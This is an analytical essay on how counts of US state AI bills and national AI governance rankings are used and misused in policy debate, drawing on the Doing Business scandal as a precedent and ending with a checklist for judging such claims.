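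- Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, used a Vanderbilt University database to argue against preemption for the Consumer Federation of America.
- Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) has a count that stops in late June.
- Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) is limited to bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI.
- The IAPP tracker lists only private-sector bills that apply across industries, as IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* explains.

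| Count for 2025 | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState, full year | 1,208 | 144 |
| Vanderbilt, to 11 August, in Winters and Weiland | 1,065 | 219 |
| Brookings, to 27 June | 260 | 22 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, to autumn | 210 | 11, with 9 awaiting a decision |
| IAPP tracker, to July, in Winters and Weiland | 56 | 6 |

The two broadest counts agree fairly well on bills but not on laws. Vanderbilt's database had 219 laws by August, while MultiState had only 144 by the end of the year. Part of the gap may arise because New York often introduces the same bill in both chambers, and MultiState counts each pair once in its list of laws but twice in its list of bills. This double counting also makes MultiState's passage rate look slightly lower than it is.

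### How many laws bound AI companies?

MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (November 2025) sorts the 136 laws the company had found by then. Sixty-five concerned deepfakes, 19 covered only government use of AI, and 26 imposed no duties on anyone. The remaining 26 imposed mandates on private developers or deployers (businesses that use AI systems). The final total of such laws for the year was 28.

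The 26 laws are a mixed group. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. Oregon's HB 2748 bars nonhumans from using certain nursing titles, and a Utah law on the list only extends an existing act's expiry date. The list omits a Texas law that requires AI apps and websites to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request, although MultiState itself calls that law a mandate in its commentary. A second coder could reasonably count 20 or 35, but not 1,000.

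Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the bills in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills*. Adler estimates that about 40% weren't really about AI and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on developers, which leaves about 60 of 1,000 bills. Adler would be surprised if more than 40 or so mattered for frontier AI in a given year, and most of those would fail.

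Frazier and Thierer partly concede the point. They praise bills that study AI or promote its use in government, and a Montana law that protects access to computing power. They also say that the "vast majority" of their 1,000 bills were state bills, so the total includes some federal ones. But they maintain that most state bills try to regulate in some way, which is hard to reconcile with either MultiState's sorting or Adler's.

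### The other side's numbers

Opponents of preemption also made weak arguments from counts. To rebut the idea that Democratic states were setting the agenda, Winters and Weiland point out that 62% of the 219 new laws came from states that Trump won in 2024. Trump won 31 of the 50 states, also 62%, so one would expect that share if party made no difference. But of the 26 laws on MultiState's list that bind companies, only nine came from states that Trump won, and California alone passed eight.

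A company has to obey the laws that apply to it, however many other bills legislators introduce, so it is beside the point that 1,000 bills is only 0.4% of the nearly 250,000 that state legislators introduce in a year.

Hayden's (2026) memo for the Institute for Family Studies, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counts 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and finds that only 33 of them, in 12 states, specifically regulate developers or deployers. MultiState's list has 26 laws from 13 states in the 2025 sessions alone, so the two teams can't have used the same rule, although Hayden draws on MultiState's data and quotes its total of 26. Hayden also dismisses the idea of a patchwork of "1,200" laws, but Sacks's figure was for bills.

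Counts like these rebut the claim that companies face 1,000 sets of rules, but not the best argument for preemption, which doesn't depend on there being many laws. AI developers sell the same model nationwide, so one strict law in California can affect users in Ohio. If that law is bad, having only six laws in total doesn't solve the problem.

Some supporters of preemption have moved towards this argument. The R Street Institute, where Thierer works, now considers the spread of bad ideas between states more worrying than the number of bills (*AI Policy Contagion*). Engine, which lobbies for startups, similarly argues that the content of nearly 100 chatbot bills, at least a dozen of which became law, matters more than their number (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026).

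But people still cite large numbers. In March 2026, the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cited over 800 new bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

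On 1 December 2026 CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, released its own survey of state bills and called for a consistent national approach. In the announcement, CCIA warns of varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards, which are the right things to argue about, but it doesn't name two laws that a company can't obey at the same time. The frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois would be a good place to look for such a conflict. According to Engine, the Illinois bill follows the other two on transparency and adds mandatory outside audits from 2028. The audits add a cost, but a developer could apparently comply with all three.

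Similar counts of laws can also hide changes in their content. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. In 2026, though, fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, while Colorado cut back its broad law on algorithmic discrimination, one of the two kinds of law that most worried Frazier and Thierer.

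### When the scorer is also a campaigner

CAIDP rates governments and also lobbies them. Its researchers write a narrative report on each country from public sources, then turn it into a rating. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* lists encouraging countries to change as one of its objectives. CAIDP lists its index on the same web page as its campaigns, which include a May 2025 letter urging state attorneys general to oppose preemption. In July 2026 it filed a court brief supporting a California law on the transparency of training data.

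An advocate can still count accurately, and CAIDP shows its evidence. The 2025 edition of its index has about 1,500 pages and more than 7,000 footnotes, according to *The bible of AI and democracy is here* (Spanz, 2025). A reader who distrusts a rating can look up the sources, which some neutral-looking indexes don't allow.

Using the scores as evidence for the campaign is a problem. CAIDP's founder, Marc Rotenberg, used the 2026 index to argue that there is "near-universal consensus" on AI and democratic values, in slides hosted by Ivey Business School. His first piece of evidence is that 45 countries have signed or ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty. That is half of the 90 countries in the index and less than a quarter of UN members. Signing also raises a country's rating, so a high rating and a signature aren't independent evidence of agreement.

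Preemption could create a similar loop. CAIDP's raters may give the United States credit for state laws. If Congress overrode those laws, the American rating could fall, and CAIDP could then cite the fall as evidence that preemption was a mistake. But the lower rating would only reflect CAIDP's existing view that the laws were good.

It is hard to show that any government has changed a policy to reach a higher CAIDP tier. Uruguay joined the treaty in September 2025, for example, but governments sign treaties for many reasons. The American downgrade is unlikely to embarrass the Trump administration, because it followed from the administration's deliberate decisions.

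### Why officials care about their rank

Governments are more willing to publicize a rank that flatters them, as Ukraine's digital ministry did when the country gained 14 places in the Oxford Insights index. The index also changed its question and indicators that year, so nobody can tell from the two ranks how much of the rise came from Ukrainian policy. The Philippines' reported gain went from seven places to 13 when Oxford Insights corrected its figures, a change unrelated to Philippine policy.

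Political scientists call scores like these "global performance indicators". Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons describe three ways these indicators put pressure on a government. Journalists and opposition parties can use a bad rank at home, officials care what their foreign counterparts think of them, and outsiders such as investors may act on the ranking. A rank also makes it easy to compare a country with its neighbours, and a newspaper can report it in a headline without explaining any law.

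In *Politics by Number* (2015), Kelley and Simmons examined the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which grades other governments. They found that grading made governments more likely to criminalize trafficking. The effect may not carry over to AI indexes, because countries with very poor trafficking grades can lose American aid, and AI indexes carry no such penalty.

Pressure also encourages officials to raise the score with the least effort. Under the Global Index on Responsible AI's formula, a single guideline that applies to both government and companies can earn 9 of the 22 points on a policy indicator. A government with no AI policies could gain about 24 points out of 100 by publishing guidelines on all 17 topics, without giving anyone a legal right. The average country scores 35.

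In a foreword to the report by Adams and colleagues, the philanthropist Vilas Dhar warns that once nearly every government has a framework, "recognition begins to stand in for remedy." Dhar thinks the index avoids this problem because it measures whether frameworks reach people. That is only partly true, since the type of document still decides more than half of the points.

### The Doing Business precedent

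The World Bank's *Doing Business* report shows what can happen when a legal index becomes very influential. It first appeared in 2003 and grew to cover 190 economies. Local lawyers and other experts described the rules for a standard case, such as opening a limited company in the country's largest business city. The Bank's staff turned the answers into scores for ten topics, including construction permits, taxes and contract enforcement, and averaged those scores to rank the economies. The topic on minority investors grew out of the anti-self-dealing index by Simeon Djankov, one of the report's founders, and his colleagues.

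In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found that governments responded to the ranking, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to improve their position. India ran a campaign across several ministries, rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years, and began ranking its own states. The World Bank counted more than 3,000 reforms over the life of the report.

In 2020 the Bank paused publication because of irregularities in the data. Its review found problems in China's figures in the 2018 edition and in those of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that staff had altered China's data under pressure from senior management. China would have fallen to 85th, but the published report kept it at 78th, its rank from the year before. Kristalina Georgieva,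 the Bank's chief executive at the time, disputed the findings. The Bank ended the report that month.

Defenders of *Doing Business* argue that the scandal concerned a few data points, while the reforms were real. This is a serious argument, since a government that cuts the steps for registering a company has made a useful change even if its rank was off by seven places. The attention ministers paid to the rankings, which encouraged these reforms, also gave people a reason to pressure the statisticians.

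The defence is weaker on whether the reforms made much difference to businesses. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), by Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, compared the times that *Doing Business* gave for procedures such as getting a construction permit with the times that firms reported in the Bank's surveys. The official times were a poor guide to what firms experienced, partly because officials in many countries don't enforce the written rules evenly. A reform that shortens the legal procedure may therefore improve a country's rank without saving most firms any time.

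The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, first came out in 2024 with 50 economies. It adds surveys of firms to the experts' answers and has no overall ranking. The Bank probably gets less press coverage without a ranking, but countries no longer risk the embarrassment of falling seven places.

### Which claims can the data support?

The same database can support one sentence and fail to support another that sounds much like it.

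| Claim | What it needs | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Country X has a binding duty Y | The clause, the type of document, whom it covers and the date it takes effect | Yes, if the clause is quoted |
| Country X has no rule on Y | A search in the original language that includes general law | Usually only as "none found" |
| X has more AI law than Z | One counting rule for both countries, and a check with a second rule | Depends on the counting rule |
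| States proposed 1,200 AI bills | The tracker, its definition and the date | Yes, as a measure of legislators' interest, not of the burden on companies |
| X and Z both regulate "AI safety" | The original terms and the text of the duties | Not from a shared English code |
| X ranks three places above Z | Rank intervals that don't overlap, or proof that X stays ahead under every method | Not if the intervals overlap and there is no such proof |
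| X has risen ten places | Both years scored by the same method | Not if the method changed |
| The ranking made X reform | Dates, and a comparison with similar countries that weren't ranked | Rarely |
| X's AI is safer | Data on incidents, or tests of the systems | No |

The last claim is the least supported, though it is the most tempting. The index records what governments have written and done, and Adams and colleagues state that it doesn't directly assess AI systems or the conduct of AI companies. A country with excellent laws could still have dangerous products because nobody enforces the laws, and a country with few laws could have few incidents because hardly anyone there uses AI.

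### Is a flawed index better than an anecdote?

Without counts, the debate about state laws would have been about a few famous examples. The White House fact sheet says that California and Colorado are considering making AI companies "insert left-wing ideology in their programming". A legislator who heard only that might assume most state AI laws were similar. MultiState's sorting shows that nearly half of the 2025 laws were about deepfakes, and its errors are far too small to change that conclusion.

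The case against indexes is that they look more exact than they are. Indonesia's score of 38.83 out of 100 suggests a measurement accurate to four digits, but a more persistent researcher could have moved the country 12 places in the ranking. People are less likely to question a precise score than an anecdote, which they can see is only one example, and a minister whose country ranks badly may spend money on improving its rank.

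Both arguments are right about different uses. An index or count is better than an anecdote for showing large differences and for finding laws that nobody in the debate had heard of, but it is worse than a single well-chosen law when that law is the problem. If Colorado's statute is unworkable, the evidence is in the statute, not in a count of other states' bills.

For a reader who meets a ranking in a speech or a news story, a few questions catch most of the problems:

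1. Who made the ranking, and do they campaign or sell advice on the same subject?
2. What question was it built to answer, and is the speaker using it to answer a different one?
3. Which component creates the gap between the two countries?
4. Did more than one person code each country independently, as with most scores from the democracy project V-Dem, and how often did they agree?
5. How wide is the rank interval, and does it allow for coding errors as well as changes in the formula?
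6. Did the method change since the edition the speaker is comparing it with?
7. Can you find the clause behind one of the scores, and does it say what the score implies?
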